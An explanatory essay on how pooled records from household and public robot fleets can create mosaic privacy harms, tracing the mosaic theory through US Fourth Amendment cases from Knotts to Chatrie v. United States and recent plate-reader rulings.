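# Privacy harms from pooled data in fleets of household and public robots

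## How robot fleets pool data and what makes the result harmful

Household and public robots are machines that sense their surroundings, process what they sense and act on the physical world. They include robot vacuum cleaners, pavement delivery robots and driverless taxis. They all record as they work, because they must keep track of where people and furniture are to move among them. Most of what they record is mundane, such as that a hallway was empty at noon, a parcel reached a doorstep or a passenger got out at a corner.

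A fleet is a group of robots that share records, directly or through a common store, whether or not one company owns them all. Pooling means combining records from several robots so that someone can search or analyse them together. The worry is that pooled records can reveal who a person is, where they go and what happens in their home, even when each record looks harmless alone. Nobody appears to have measured this effect from end to end in a working fleet of different kinds of robots, so the case that it exists rests on legal and mathematical arguments, experiments with other kinds of data, and evidence about what particular robots collect and where that data goes.

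### Mosaic harm and the single intrusive recording

A mosaic harm is a loss of privacy that comes from a combination of records, none of which would cause it alone. Deleting enough of those records helps, even though the remaining ones are unchanged. By contrast, when a development version of the Roomba photographed someone in the bathroom and the picture leaked, the harm came from a single image, and deleting every other record about that person would not have helped. A reviewer who checked recordings one at a time for sensitive content would block that photograph but approve every record that contributes to a mosaic harm.

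The legal scholar Daniel Solove named these problems separately in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006). According to Open Rights Group's summary of the taxonomy, the bathroom photograph is "exposure", which reveals bodily or emotional matters that people learn to conceal. The mosaic is "aggregation", in which scattered facts begin to form a portrait and "the whole becomes greater than the parts". Solove distinguished aggregation from "identification", which ties data to a living person. A database can hold a great deal about someone and rarely affect her daily life, while guards in a world of checkpoints would constantly know people's names but have little else on file about them. Pooled robot data can combine aggregation with identification, because the robots meet people in person and also keep records.

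A single robot can meet the definition of a mosaic by accumulating records over time. *Themes and Research Directions in Privacy-Sensitive Robotics* (Rueben, Aroyo and colleagues, 2018) describes a home robot that observes a family's daily routine while software looks for patterns in it. A fleet's records extend beyond the house to include visitors and neighbours, so only some of the harm that people attribute to fleets depends on having a fleet.

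### What the robots record

Sensors vary by model, but the main types of robot differ in fairly predictable ways. Lidar, mentioned several times below, is a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional point cloud.

| Robot | Usual sensors | What the records can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Bump sensors, lidar or a camera, sometimes a microphone | Floor plan, cleaning times, blocked or occupied rooms |
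| Home humanoid | Several cameras, microphones, force sensors in the hands and joints | Video of chores, speech, where the household keeps things, who is in the room |
| Delivery robot | Cameras, satellite positioning, distance sensors | Route, arrival time, when the door opened, people passing |
| Robotaxi | Cameras, lidar, radar, often cabin cameras | The street around the car, pick-ups and drop-offs, the rider's account |
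| Security robot | Cameras, microphones, sometimes thermal sensors and phone-signal receivers | Passers-by, vehicles, phones that come near |

Most current robot vacuums map the home, according to *Calm Surveillance in the Leaky Home* by Wellendorf, Søilen and Veel, and Trifo advertises that its Lucy model quickly identifies people, pets and furniture. Robots in public places may also collect details that people provide willingly. *When robots are everywhere, what happens to the data they collect?*, by the security researcher Brittany Postnikoff for Brookings, describes guide robots at Incheon airport in South Korea that scanned boarding passes, photographed travellers and asked for email addresses to send them the pictures.

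When data from several robots is combined, routine logs matter at least as much as video. Video needs processing before it can be compared with other data, while a log entry already includes a time and a place, which are enough to match it with an entry from another robot. Logs also take up almost no storage, so a company has little practical reason to delete them.

### Why engineers want pooling, and how it happens

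Engineers have good reasons to pool data from robots. If one robotaxi finds a closed lane, a shared map lets the next car avoid it. If a lorry blocks a car's view of a child stepping into the road, another vehicle that can see the child can warn that car. Training also needs pooled data, because the odd situations that cause failures are rare for any one robot but occur every day across a thousand.

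Robot fleets usually pool data by uploading it to the maker's servers. Rueben and colleagues sort robots by where they process data: on board, on a nearby phone or computer, or on outside machines, usually a cloud service's. They put the Roomba of the time in the first group and SoftBank's Pepper and the talking doll Hello Barbie in the last. They thought on-board processing was best for privacy, though it limits performance. Uploading can also give other people access to the data. In remote robot learning, a distant operator steers the robot through a task such as grasping so that it can later do the task itself, and this may let a stranger see into someone's kitchen through a camera. The robotics company Willow Garage ended its Heaphy project on remote learning partly because of the privacy and security problems.

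Robots can also share data directly with one another, without a central store, though there is little evidence that this harms privacy. Rueben and colleagues raise the possibility that robots exchanging information in order to learn will pass on something a user wanted kept private, and Postnikoff notes that robots can process information collectively. Neither source documents a household or public fleet in which this led to a privacy loss. Direct sharing still deserves attention because a promise that data never goes to the cloud may not stop a robot from sending it to another robot nearby.

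Finally, somebody, such as a company that buys the manufacturer, can join records long after the robots made them, for a purpose unrelated to the robots' work. In *Your Robot Might Be Inadvertently or Deliberately Spying on You*, Eleshin, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) relay a scenario in which parents buy a learning robot for a disabled child and stop using it after three years. A larger corporation later takes over the manufacturer and, when the child is thirty, merges his records with a bigger dataset without asking him. The scenario is hypothetical, but it requires nothing more unusual than a company sale.

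The same authors looked at 20 American robot companies and found that three-quarters shared data with third parties, mostly for analytics or with affiliates and brokers. Three of the 20 had no privacy policy on their websites. The sample is weak evidence about robots in homes because 11 of the companies made only industrial robots. Privacy policies also show what companies reserve the right to do, which may be more than they actually do.

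Police can also join records. *Robots in the Age of Digital Surveillance*, by Stop Killer Robots, cites 2022 reporting that San Francisco police had already asked several times for footage from self-driving cars. An intruder could get the data too. Taking over a single toy, as hackers did with Hello Barbie, exposes one child's conversations, but breaking into a pooled store exposes records from many robots, with much of the joining already done.

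Outsiders cannot easily tell which route a robot's data takes. Postnikoff searched the airport's website to find out who was responsible for the Incheon robots, without success. She eventually learned from news articles that the airport had deployed them and LG had developed them. Either could have been responsible, and she found no privacy policy from either.

### An example from one household

For example, a woman might live alone and own a robot vacuum that logs which rooms are in use so that it can clean the empty ones. For months, the log shows her bedroom empty by breakfast. Then it shows the bedroom in use all day and the study empty. A delivery robot from another company records when it reaches her door and when someone takes the parcel. She used to take parcels in after work, but now someone opens the door mid-morning. A robotaxi company's records show that a customer who had never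 travelled to her street before now gets out near her house every morning and leaves every evening.

Each log alone has an ordinary explanation. The resident may have rearranged her rooms or started shopping online more, and the taxi passenger may have a new job nearby. But someone with all the logs could infer that the resident is ill and that the passenger is looking after her.

Reaching that conclusion takes two kinds of step, and either can fail on its own. The first is linking, which means deciding that two records concern the same person or household. Linking the vacuum to the delivery robot is easy if both companies hold her address. Linking the taxi is harder, because several houses share the same stretch of kerb. But if the vacuum's log shows the hall in use moments after the car stops, morning after morning, the passenger is probably going into this house and not the one beside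 it. The morning drop-offs also have to be linked to one passenger. This is easy if they were all booked under a single account, but a visitor who used several accounts would have to be matched by appearance.

No record mentions illness or care, so someone has to infer them from a bedroom in daytime use, a door that opens at unusual hours and a visitor who keeps working hours. The same facts would fit a new baby and a grandmother who comes to help. Combining the records makes some other explanations less likely. The parcels count against the resident having simply gone away, and the drop-offs count against her working from bed on her own. Illness is a reasonable suspicion, but the evidence is well short of proof.

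If the taxi records reached the pool without the passenger's name, someone would also have to re-identify them, which means attaching a name or a known person to records that carried none. The place where the ride begins each morning would be a good start, because it is very likely the carer's own home. The carer agreed only to the taxi company's terms, and she is a bystander to the vacuum and the delivery robot, which record her although she neither owns nor uses them.

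Mistakes could also harm the woman in this example. A bad link would record her neighbour's visitor as hers, and a bad inference would record an illness she does not have. An employer or insurer who acted on either could hurt her, and she would have trouble correcting a conclusion she had never seen.

### From intelligence work to robots

The idea is much older than robot fleets, and it began as an argument for government secrecy. In *Halkin v. Helms*, opponents of the Vietnam War sued American officials over the interception of their international messages and asked the National Security Agency to say whether it had acquired them. They thought this fact alone would reveal nothing sensitive. Judge Robb (1978) called that naive, because a foreign government that had been in touch with several of the plaintiffs could compare whose messages the agency had acquired with whose it had missed, and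 so work out which circuits it was monitoring. He likened modern intelligence gathering to "the construction of a mosaic" out of innocuous pieces, and the court let the agency withhold the information from the people it may have spied on.

The mosaic theory holds that small items of information can become significant in combination. David Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, traced how the theory developed in cases where citizens asked for government documents. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, draws the distinction that matters most for robots. The theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but people usually use it to justify an action, such as withholding a particular document. They then have to show that the specific items involved would combine in the way they claim.

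In 1982 a federal district court let the Navy withhold lists of the prescription drugs it supplied to the doctor's office that serves Congress, although the lists named no patients. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1982) reported that the court borrowed the mosaic reasoning used in intelligence cases, under which a drug on the list might be the missing link for someone who already knew fragments about a member's health. The following year the appeals court unanimously ordered the lists released because the Navy had not shown a "substantial probability" that disclosure would lead to an invasion of privacy, the standard described in FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 6*.

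The household example is also a guess about somebody's health, so the appeals court's question applies to it. The case for harm is stronger here in one respect, because the robot logs point to one address with one resident, while the drug lists covered a large group of possible patients. But an observer would still have to rule out enough of the innocent explanations, and experiments are needed to show how often that succeeds.

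Judges later applied a version of the theory in constitutional law on police tracking, as Just Security recounts, but Solove had already used it to defend the privacy of ordinary people. Solove (2007), in *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy*, responds to the common claim that law-abiding people have no reason to mind surveillance. He imagines a woman whose telephone records show calls to her parents, a friend in Canada, a video shop and a pizza place. She would happily tell anyone about each call, but Solove argues that this settles little, because facts people would not bother to conceal can, when combined, reveal facts they very much want to conceal. He concedes that aggregation hardly troubles someone who truly has nothing to hide, but doubts that many such people exist.

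Richard Posner, a judge whom Solove quotes, objected more persuasively that computers cannot invade anyone's privacy just by processing data, because they are not sentient. This argument has some force for a pool of robot logs that nobody ever queries, but much less once the software flags a household and a person acts on the flag. Solove also counts harms that need no human reader, such as leaving people powerless to find out what a database holds about them or to correct it.

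Another critic, Ann Bartow, complained that Solove's account of privacy lacked "enough dead bodies". Solove replied that privacy is often lost the way a river is polluted, through many minor acts by different parties. The comparison suits fleets. In the household example, three companies each kept an unremarkable log, and it would be hard to say which of them wronged the woman.

Early writing on robots and privacy was mostly about single robots. In the chapter *Robots and Privacy* (2012), Ryan Calo divides the effects into direct surveillance, increased access to private places, and social meaning, meaning that people respond to a robot as though somebody were there. In his summary of the chapter, he warns that records of how people treat a social robot could "make a psychotherapist jealous". That danger is real, but one revealing record from one robot would be enough to cause it.

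Margot Kaminski's *Robots in the Home* (2015) distinguishes the harm done when a robot records what people assumed it would not from the harm done when that data is later shared and processed. Sharing can violate what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, the expectation that information given in one setting will stay under that setting's rules. Using a log to help a vacuum avoid an occupied bedroom meets this expectation, but combining the log with a taxi company's records violates it. Kaminski expects people who no longer trust that their home is private to share less there and to conform more. She also asks whether letting a robot into a room means agreeing to let it record, and whether it means letting in the third parties the robot communicates with.

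The remedies that followed dealt largely with what a robot's camera captures. Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017), in *Averting Robot Eyes*, assess technology that could help home robots "avert their eyes", and the Vienna workshop paper proposes blurring documents and keeping robots out of bedrooms at night. Such measures could well have prevented the bathroom photograph, but they would not affect the data on delivery times and taxi drop-offs.

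## The mosaic theory in US courts, from GPS tracking to license plate cameras

Delivery times and taxi drop-offs are records of where people were and when. American courts have argued since the 1980s about whether police need a warrant to collect such records, and their rulings contain the most developed legal thinking about harm from combined data. The governing law is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. A "search" here means a government intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable, and it usually requires a warrant. In Fourth Amendment law, the mosaic theory holds that many acts of observation can together be a search even if each would be lawful alone. The leading decision is now the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which protects phone location records more strongly than the mosaic theory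 would, and for partly different reasons.

### From a beeper to a month of GPS

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search because anyone on the road could have watched the car go by. The defendant warned that this reasoning would let police monitor any citizen all day. The Court replied that "different constitutional principles" might apply if such surveillance ever became possible, but it did not decide the question.

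In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington used the mosaic reasoning of the national security cases to limit police surveillance. Police had attached a GPS tracker to the car of Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner they suspected of dealing cocaine, and recorded its movements around the clock for four weeks. The judges gave two reasons why *Knotts* did not settle the case. First, Jones had not actually exposed all his movements to the public, because a stranger might have seen any one of his trips but was very unlikely to have seen them all. Second, the full record could reveal things that no single trip would, such as whether he went to church every week, drank heavily or was having medical treatment.

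The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), mostly on a different ground. Five justices held that police had carried out a search by physically attaching the GPS device to the car. That reasoning gives little protection against a robot, which can record people without touching anything they own. But an overlapping group of five justices, in two opinions, accepted that long-term GPS tracking invades privacy whether or not anyone touches the car. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, accepted short-term tracking on public roads but not four weeks of it, because people had never expected police to be able to catalogue a car's every movement for so long. Justice Sotomayor thought that even brief tracking could be too revealing, since one trip might be to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic.

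### Kerr's objections

Months after *Jones*, the law professor Orin Kerr argued in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012) that courts should reject the theory because they could not apply it consistently. Judges had traditionally asked whether each step of an investigation was a search by itself. Under the mosaic theory, they would consider the steps together, and Kerr thought this raised questions they had no principled way to answer.

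Under the mosaic theory, courts must decide how long tracking can last before it becomes a search. If 28 days of tracking is a search, a court still has to decide about ten days, or about 28 days with a gap in the middle. Courts must also decide which tools count, since following someone on foot, watching through a fixed camera, tracking a phone and requesting bank records can all help build up a picture of someone's life. It is also unclear which acts to group together. One police force might track a car for a week while another looks at the same person's phone records, and neither may know about the other. Kerr added that an officer's lawful act on Monday could become part of an unlawful search because of something a colleague did on Friday, which would make it hard to say which evidence a court should throw out.

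Alito had already replied in *Jones* that officers who are unsure can always get a warrant. This helps with a planned investigation of a known suspect, but less with a quick query whose results nobody can predict. Slobogin (2012), in *Making the Most of United States v. Jones in a Surveillance Society*, proposed that legislatures draw the lines, through a statute requiring police to have stronger justification the longer surveillance lasts. Legislatures can set an arbitrary number more comfortably than judges can. Time limits address duration, but they provide no way to count different kinds of data together, such as an hour of camera footage and a page of taxi records.

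According to the review *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, Kerr prefers to apply the rules for physical searches to digital ones wherever he can, and to change them when a technology upsets the old balance between police power and privacy. But he objected to a test in which the same act is sometimes a search and sometimes not, depending on what else the police have done.

### Seven days of phone records and a plane over Baltimore

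The Supreme Court came close to adopting the theory in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had made phone companies hand over records of which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The data was rough by current standards, logging the phone about 101 times a day and placing it only within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Even so, the Court held that obtaining seven days of it was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". It stressed that police could use the records to retrace the movements of someone nobody had suspected when the records were made.

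The Court also had to consider the third-party doctrine, the rule that a person generally loses Fourth Amendment protection for information given to someone else. The rule comes from two 1970s cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers. The Court declined to apply it to cell tower records, reasoning that they are far more revealing and that people who carry phones don't really choose to share them. It did not decide whether police could obtain less than seven days of these records without a warrant.

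*Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) involved the surveillance most like that of a robot fleet. Baltimore's police had hired a company to fly planes over the city by day and photograph most of it every second. People appeared as little more than dots, and the planes could not follow them overnight. A narrow majority of the full Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and Maryland, nevertheless held that using the images was a search. The majority reasoned that people's movements are so habitual that a few points are usually enough to identify them, especially once police compare the images with other sources such as ground cameras. The ruling is a clear example of the mosaic argument, because the programme was unlawful for what analysts could work out by combining nameless and individually harmless dots.

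Most lower courts were more cautious. Matthew Tokson, a law professor, studied 857 state and federal judgments that cited *Carpenter* up to March 2021. He found that outcomes depended largely on how revealing the data was, how much of it police had obtained, and whether people had disclosed it automatically or by choice. The survey *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* found that judges' explanations were less consistent. Lower courts, like the Supreme Court, moved between several rationales, including how private the information was, whether some other law forbade the government's conduct, and policy. Both findings can be true, since judges may respond to similar facts while disagreeing about why they matter. Tokson's result is some evidence against Kerr's prediction of chaos, although a pattern across hundreds of cases may not help an officer decide about one.

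### Chatrie v. United States

In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police could not identify him, but witnesses and camera footage suggested he had been using a phone. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to provide data about all phones near a place at a particular time.

The data came from Google's Location History service, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, whether or not the owner was using the phone. It could locate the phone to within 20 metres and estimate which floor of a building it was on. More than 500 million people had turned the service on.

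Police and Google worked through the records in three stages:

1. Google supplied records without names for the 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery.
2. Police chose nine of them, and Google showed where those nine had gone over two hours, including outside the circle.
3. Police chose three, and Google gave their names. One was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and afterwards headed towards a residential area.

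These steps are much the same as those for linking and re-identifying people from robot logs, and innocent people's data went through them too. Justice Jackson pointed out in a concurring opinion that the records of three of the nine users showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital, and that police had originally asked for fuller data on all 19. Police narrowed the request only because Google insisted.

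On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's data was a search. Kagan wrote the opinion, joined by Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court.

The government mainly argued that two hours of data reveals too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that two hours can be enough to show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. More broadly, she said, whether police have carried out a search has never depended on how much they obtain. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. She added that limiting police to a short extract offers little protection when they can pick the most useful two hours from a complete record. In a footnote she asked how a grace period would work. If the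 limit were six hours, could an officer ask for the morning's data and then, after a half-hour break, the afternoon's? Could state and federal investigators have six hours each?

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, arguing that Location History was optional and that only about a third of Google's account holders used it. The majority was not persuaded, because Google had prompted people repeatedly to turn it on, warned some that their phones would not "work correctly" without it, and did not say in the prompt how often it would record their location. Almost everything people do on a phone involves agreeing to something, and Kagan did not think they gave up their rights by using a phone in ordinary ways. She added that users consult and edit Location History like a personal journal, so they reasonably regard it as their own.

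Gorsuch would have started from that last point. He considered the records Chatrie's property because the agreement with Google called them Chatrie's information and let him edit, export and delete them. Gorsuch also found the majority's privacy test unpredictable, and asked why following someone digitally for an hour or two should be a search when an officer could tail the same person for the same amount of time without a warrant.

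Alito dissented. He thought the Court should not have taken the case, since police had relied on a warrant in good faith and the evidence would probably be admissible anyway. He also distinguished *Carpenter* because the data covered two hours, it centred on a public place, and Chatrie had chosen to share it. He predicted that the ruling would be applied well beyond phone locations, and asked whether police would soon need a warrant for somebody's Amazon purchases. Thomas joined only the part about whether to decide the case. Barrett did not object to hearing it but agreed with most of Alito's privacy analysis.

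Because of the good-faith exception Alito described, the ruling will probably not help Chatrie himself, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Police also cannot repeat this request, since Google moved Location History onto users' devices in 2025. The decision still matters because many other apps collect locations. It may also affect other searches of big databases for an unknown suspect. NC Criminal Law notes that nobody yet knows whether any geofence warrant can be valid.

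### What Chatrie does to the mosaic theory

*Chatrie* reaches the outcome that supporters of the mosaic theory wanted, but it is hard to describe as an application of the theory. Under *Maynard*, police could follow a car for a day without conducting a search, but the tracking became a search as the days accumulated. Under *Chatrie*, police conduct a search as soon as they take the first record from the database. This is true even if the data turn out to be dull because, as Kagan wrote, whether police have conducted a search does not depend on what they find.

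The accumulation of data still matters, but the Court now looks for a mosaic in the company's database instead of the police file. The Court protects Location History largely because it holds a near-complete account of where millions of people have been. For phone records, the ruling replaces a test of how much police have gathered with a test of what the database would let them do.

Kerr's objections help to explain the change. Kagan's questions about resetting the clock closely resemble his questions about duration and grouping, and she avoids them by treating every access as a search. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) had argued instead that obtaining Chatrie's records was probably not a search of his papers. Either approach is easier to administer than a seven-day limit.

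The database test can also be hard to apply. It works well for Location History because that database was plainly comprehensive. With a patchier one, a court has to decide how complete a database must be, which is no easier than deciding how many days of tracking are too many. The opinion gives other reasons for its result, such as the sensitivity of a single trip, the fact that people carry phones indoors and the user's sense of owning the journal. A judge faced with an incomplete database can emphasise whichever of these seems most important, which is roughly what happened next.

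### Plate readers after Chatrie

A plate reader network photographs passing vehicles and stores their plate numbers, locations and times in a searchable database. The best-known US supplier is Flock Safety. These networks are the closest working equivalent to a pooled robot fleet, because police can search records from many towns' cameras together. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in May 2025, authorities in Texas searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her life. Whatever the motive, an office in one Texas county could look for her car in states where abortion was legal.

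Before *Chatrie*, courts had consistently allowed warrantless searches of license plate camera data, reasoning that the cameras do not follow anyone minute by minute. *N.D.Ohio*, a note on a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, reproduces the judge's list of earlier cases. The searches in them ranged from two images, to "about two dozen snapshots" over ten weeks, to a query that returned the system's maximum of 2,500 results. The judge refused to exclude the evidence but warned that plate data obtained without a warrant was now at risk. In *United States of America v. Lawrence Sturdivant*, the same court called the constitutional question "close and difficult".

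The largest challenge to a whole camera network failed. Norfolk, Virginia, had more than 170 Flock cameras when two drivers sued the city, according to their lawyers at the Institute for Justice (2025). *Flok License Plate Surveillance* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that the cameras logged one driver 526 times between mid-February and early July, and the other 849 times over roughly the same period. A judge initially let the case proceed, finding that a reasonable person could think the system violated society's expectations. But on 27 January 2026, in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, the federal district court held that the programme was not a search. The decision came five months before *Chatrie*, so the judge had only *Carpenter* and the Baltimore case to work from. *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment* (Parsi, 2026) criticises the decision, and no appeals court appears to have ruled on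 it.

The first court known to have considered plate readers after *Chatrie* also found no search. In *United States v. Riley*, police investigating two kidnappings queried the Flock cameras of two California cities and got four photographs from each. Kerr, writing at Reason in September 2026, quotes the judge as explaining that the photographs could not produce a complete record of the defendant's movements, even with help from other sources. The result may be right, but the reasoning is in tension with *Chatrie*, because the judge focused on the eight photographs police obtained and the Supreme Court had just said that the quantity obtained does not matter. A stronger argument would be that the two cities' cameras could never have produced a full record of anyone's movements.

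Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma reached the opposite conclusion on 1 October, ruling a deputy's warrantless Flock search unconstitutional. The deputy had seen a car with a California plate and, for no other apparent reason, followed it and looked it up on Flock. He stopped the driver, ostensibly for changing lanes without signalling, and questioned her about her travels while still reading the results (Bot Mutiny, *Federal Judge Rules a Deputy's Warrantless Flock Search Was Unconstitutional*, 2026). The search returned a month of data, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill called the network "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance" and excluded both the Flock records and everything the deputy found in the car. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*, reports that Hill cited *Chatrie* repeatedly and held that officers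 need a warrant for some plate searches, though not necessarily all.

In late November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama refused to follow Hill, who had written that as plate readers multiplied they could come to resemble "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city". Lewis replied that a court must rule on the present facts and not speculate about what Flock might become. He held that the cameras gave only a snapshot of a car on a public road and collected nothing until somebody drove past one. He relied on the principle from *Knotts* that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their journeys on public roads.

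| Case | Records | How many | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Cell towers | About 101 a day | Yes, for seven days |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google Location History | About 720 a day | Yes, for two hours |
| *Schmidt* (January 2026) | Plate readers in one city | About four a day for one plaintiff | No |
| *Riley* (September 2026) | Plate readers in two cities | Eight photographs | No |
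| Oklahoma (October 2026) | Plate readers in several states | More than 50 in a month | Yes |

The table shows that the number of sightings cannot explain the results. Cameras recorded the Oklahoma driver's car about twice a day, less often than the Norfolk plaintiff's. Her records did span several states, and the deputy had no real reason to look her up, but neither fact makes the database more complete in the way Google's was. The deputy's lack of a reason may still have influenced the judge, because the Fourth Amendment exists partly to stop officers from rummaging through people's lives on a whim.

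None of these rulings binds other courts. A Flock spokesman told the *Washington Post* that the Oklahoma decision was against the weight of authority, and he expects an appeals court to overturn it. The Eleventh Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in Alabama, heard arguments about plate readers in *Slaybaugh* on 29 July. It had not ruled when Kerr wrote in September, and it does not appear to have ruled since.

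### Whether a middle rule can work

Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, takes recent state and federal cases as a sign that warrantless police use of plate readers is unconstitutional. This looks too strong as a count of federal trial rulings since *Chatrie*. *Riley* had gone the other way before he wrote, the Alabama ruling did so two weeks after, and Flock's spokesman says other recent Oklahoma decisions also favoured the company. Tokson's case is better read as a prediction of where *Chatrie*'s reasoning leads. A plate database, like Location History, lets police look back cheaply at the movements of people they had no reason to suspect. He also points to a record of abuse, including numerous officers who used plate readers to stalk women, and reports that more than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew their contracts.

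Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie decision actually means for ALPR technology* stresses that Location History recorded people continuously and followed them indoors, whereas plate readers photograph cars in public. The company is right that the difference is large, and it is hard to see how four sightings a day could amount to Kagan's "virtual panopticon". But Flock's argument gets weaker as police add cameras.

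Kerr's 2012 argument implies that courts will find no stable position between these two. If one photograph from one camera is not a search, and a month of sightings in several states is, then the change must come at some number in between, and no judge has a principled way to choose it. After Hill's ruling, for example, an officer in her district knows that some plate searches need a warrant but not exactly which ones. The best answer to Kerr is Tokson's survey, which suggests that courts have been weighing the amount and sensitivity of data for years with fairly consistent results, but the cases since June do not look consistent. Kerr now expects *Chatrie* to make courts rethink how the law treats plate readers, though he has not predicted the outcome.

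Of the middle rules, one based on the database seems the most promising. A court could decide once whether a particular network is dense enough to reconstruct people's movements. The threshold would still be somewhat arbitrary, but police would know before making a query whether they needed a warrant, without having to guess what it would return.

### Applying the law to robots

No court seems to have applied *Chatrie* to robot data. How it would apply depends a good deal on who gathered the data. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a vacuum maker that pools a million floor plans has not carried out a search, and neither has an insurer that buys them. When police operate a patrol robot themselves, everything it records is government surveillance. A company working under contract to the police is harder to classify. Pacific Legal Foundation's *A can of spray paint is not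 an argument* contends that Flock acts as the government's agent when a city hires it and gives police access. The same argument would apply to a security robot company with a city contract, but it would be much weaker against a robotaxi company that films the street in order to drive.

It also matters whether police demanded the data, as in *Chatrie*, or the company volunteered it. When a private party brings police something it has found, courts generally follow *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), which lets officers look at whatever the private party has already examined. That rule covers a recording of a stabbing that a robotaxi employee watches and sends to police. It would be hard to apply to bulk logs that no employee has read. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that an investigator needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had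 flagged but no Google employee had viewed. The law is less settled on informal requests, such as those San Francisco police have made for footage from self-driving cars, because a company may feel pressure to comply even though it is free to refuse.

Customers have a better claim than bystanders in some respects. A robotaxi rider with an account can often see her trip history and perhaps delete it, which makes the records look like the journal in *Chatrie* and like property under Gorsuch's approach. A pedestrian filmed by the same car has no account, no agreement and no way to see the footage. The third-party doctrine should not count against her, since she never gave the company anything, but *Knotts* weakens her claim because she was walking in public. She also cannot rely on someone else's rights. Alito noted in *Chatrie* that a defendant may not challenge a search by arguing that it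 invaded another person's privacy, so a homeowner could not have evidence excluded because a robot's log exposed a guest.

Data from inside a home has the strongest protection. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Supreme Court held that monitoring even a beeper could be a search once it revealed what was in a private house, and Kagan relied on that case to show why two hours of phone data was too much. A vacuum's log of occupied rooms reveals at least as much. The third-party doctrine is again the obstacle. Kagan's answer to it depended on phones being close to indispensable, which robot vacuums are not, and the customer chose to buy one and agreed to its terms. She might reply that the Court refused to make constitutional rights depend on how many people use a product, and that she no more meant to publish her bedroom habits than Chatrie meant to publish his movements. Her argument seems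 the better one, and rulings on smart electricity meters give it some support, but the majority wrote about phones throughout and a judge could easily limit the ruling to them. A delivery robot's record of when a parcel arrived is less protected, because it closely resembles the Amazon purchase history that Alito thought the third-party doctrine still covers.

For robots on the street, whether police need a warrant depends largely on how complete the database is. A few dozen delivery robots would record a given pedestrian only occasionally, much as plate readers record a car, and a judge who reasoned like Lewis would find no search. Thousands of robotaxis that pooled their recordings and could recognise people might come close to the coverage the planes had over Baltimore, with much sharper pictures. Pooling therefore increases the harm but also strengthens the case for requiring a warrant.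 Alito anticipated a version of this problem when he observed that companies have good reasons to combine a customer's data from several services, and that the more they do so, the harder it becomes to say which records need a warrant.

A pooled database also makes it unclear whom police have searched. Software may have to scan everyone's records to return the three that show who passed a particular corner at nine o'clock. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Revised Version of "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (2025), a post by Kerr about his draft article, reports that courts disagree about how much of a search such a scan involves. If it counts as a search of everyone in the database, it is hard to imagine a warrant that could justify it.

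The database test may protect people least when their records have not been pooled in advance. In the earlier example of the woman who seemed to be ill, suppose police asked each of the three companies separately for its log. A court that followed *Chatrie* would look at each database alone, and might well require a warrant for the vacuum's log but not for the parcel times. Nobody could infer the illness until an officer compared the logs, and *Chatrie* does not decide whether comparing them is a search. Under the older mosaic theory, a court could at least consider the three requests together, if it could answer Kerr's question about which acts to group.

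## The mathematics of combining sightings

*When Enough Is Enough*, a 2014 paper by Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues, proposes a mathematical answer to Kerr's question about which police acts to group. It argues that a set of observations becomes a mosaic once an algorithm can use it to predict something private with enough accuracy. The three logs in the household example would count as one mosaic if software could use them together to infer that the resident was ill, even if a different officer had requested each log.

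An analyst would find the point where a mosaic forms by plotting a prediction algorithm's accuracy against the length of monitoring and looking for a sharp upward bend. Bellovin and colleagues cite a phone-data study in which accuracy at guessing people's ethnicity jumped after about five weeks and again after about 27. They suggest that a prediction invades privacy once it is more than 50% likely to be right. They also tentatively propose limiting tracking without a warrant to at most about a week, because people's movements tend to repeat weekly.

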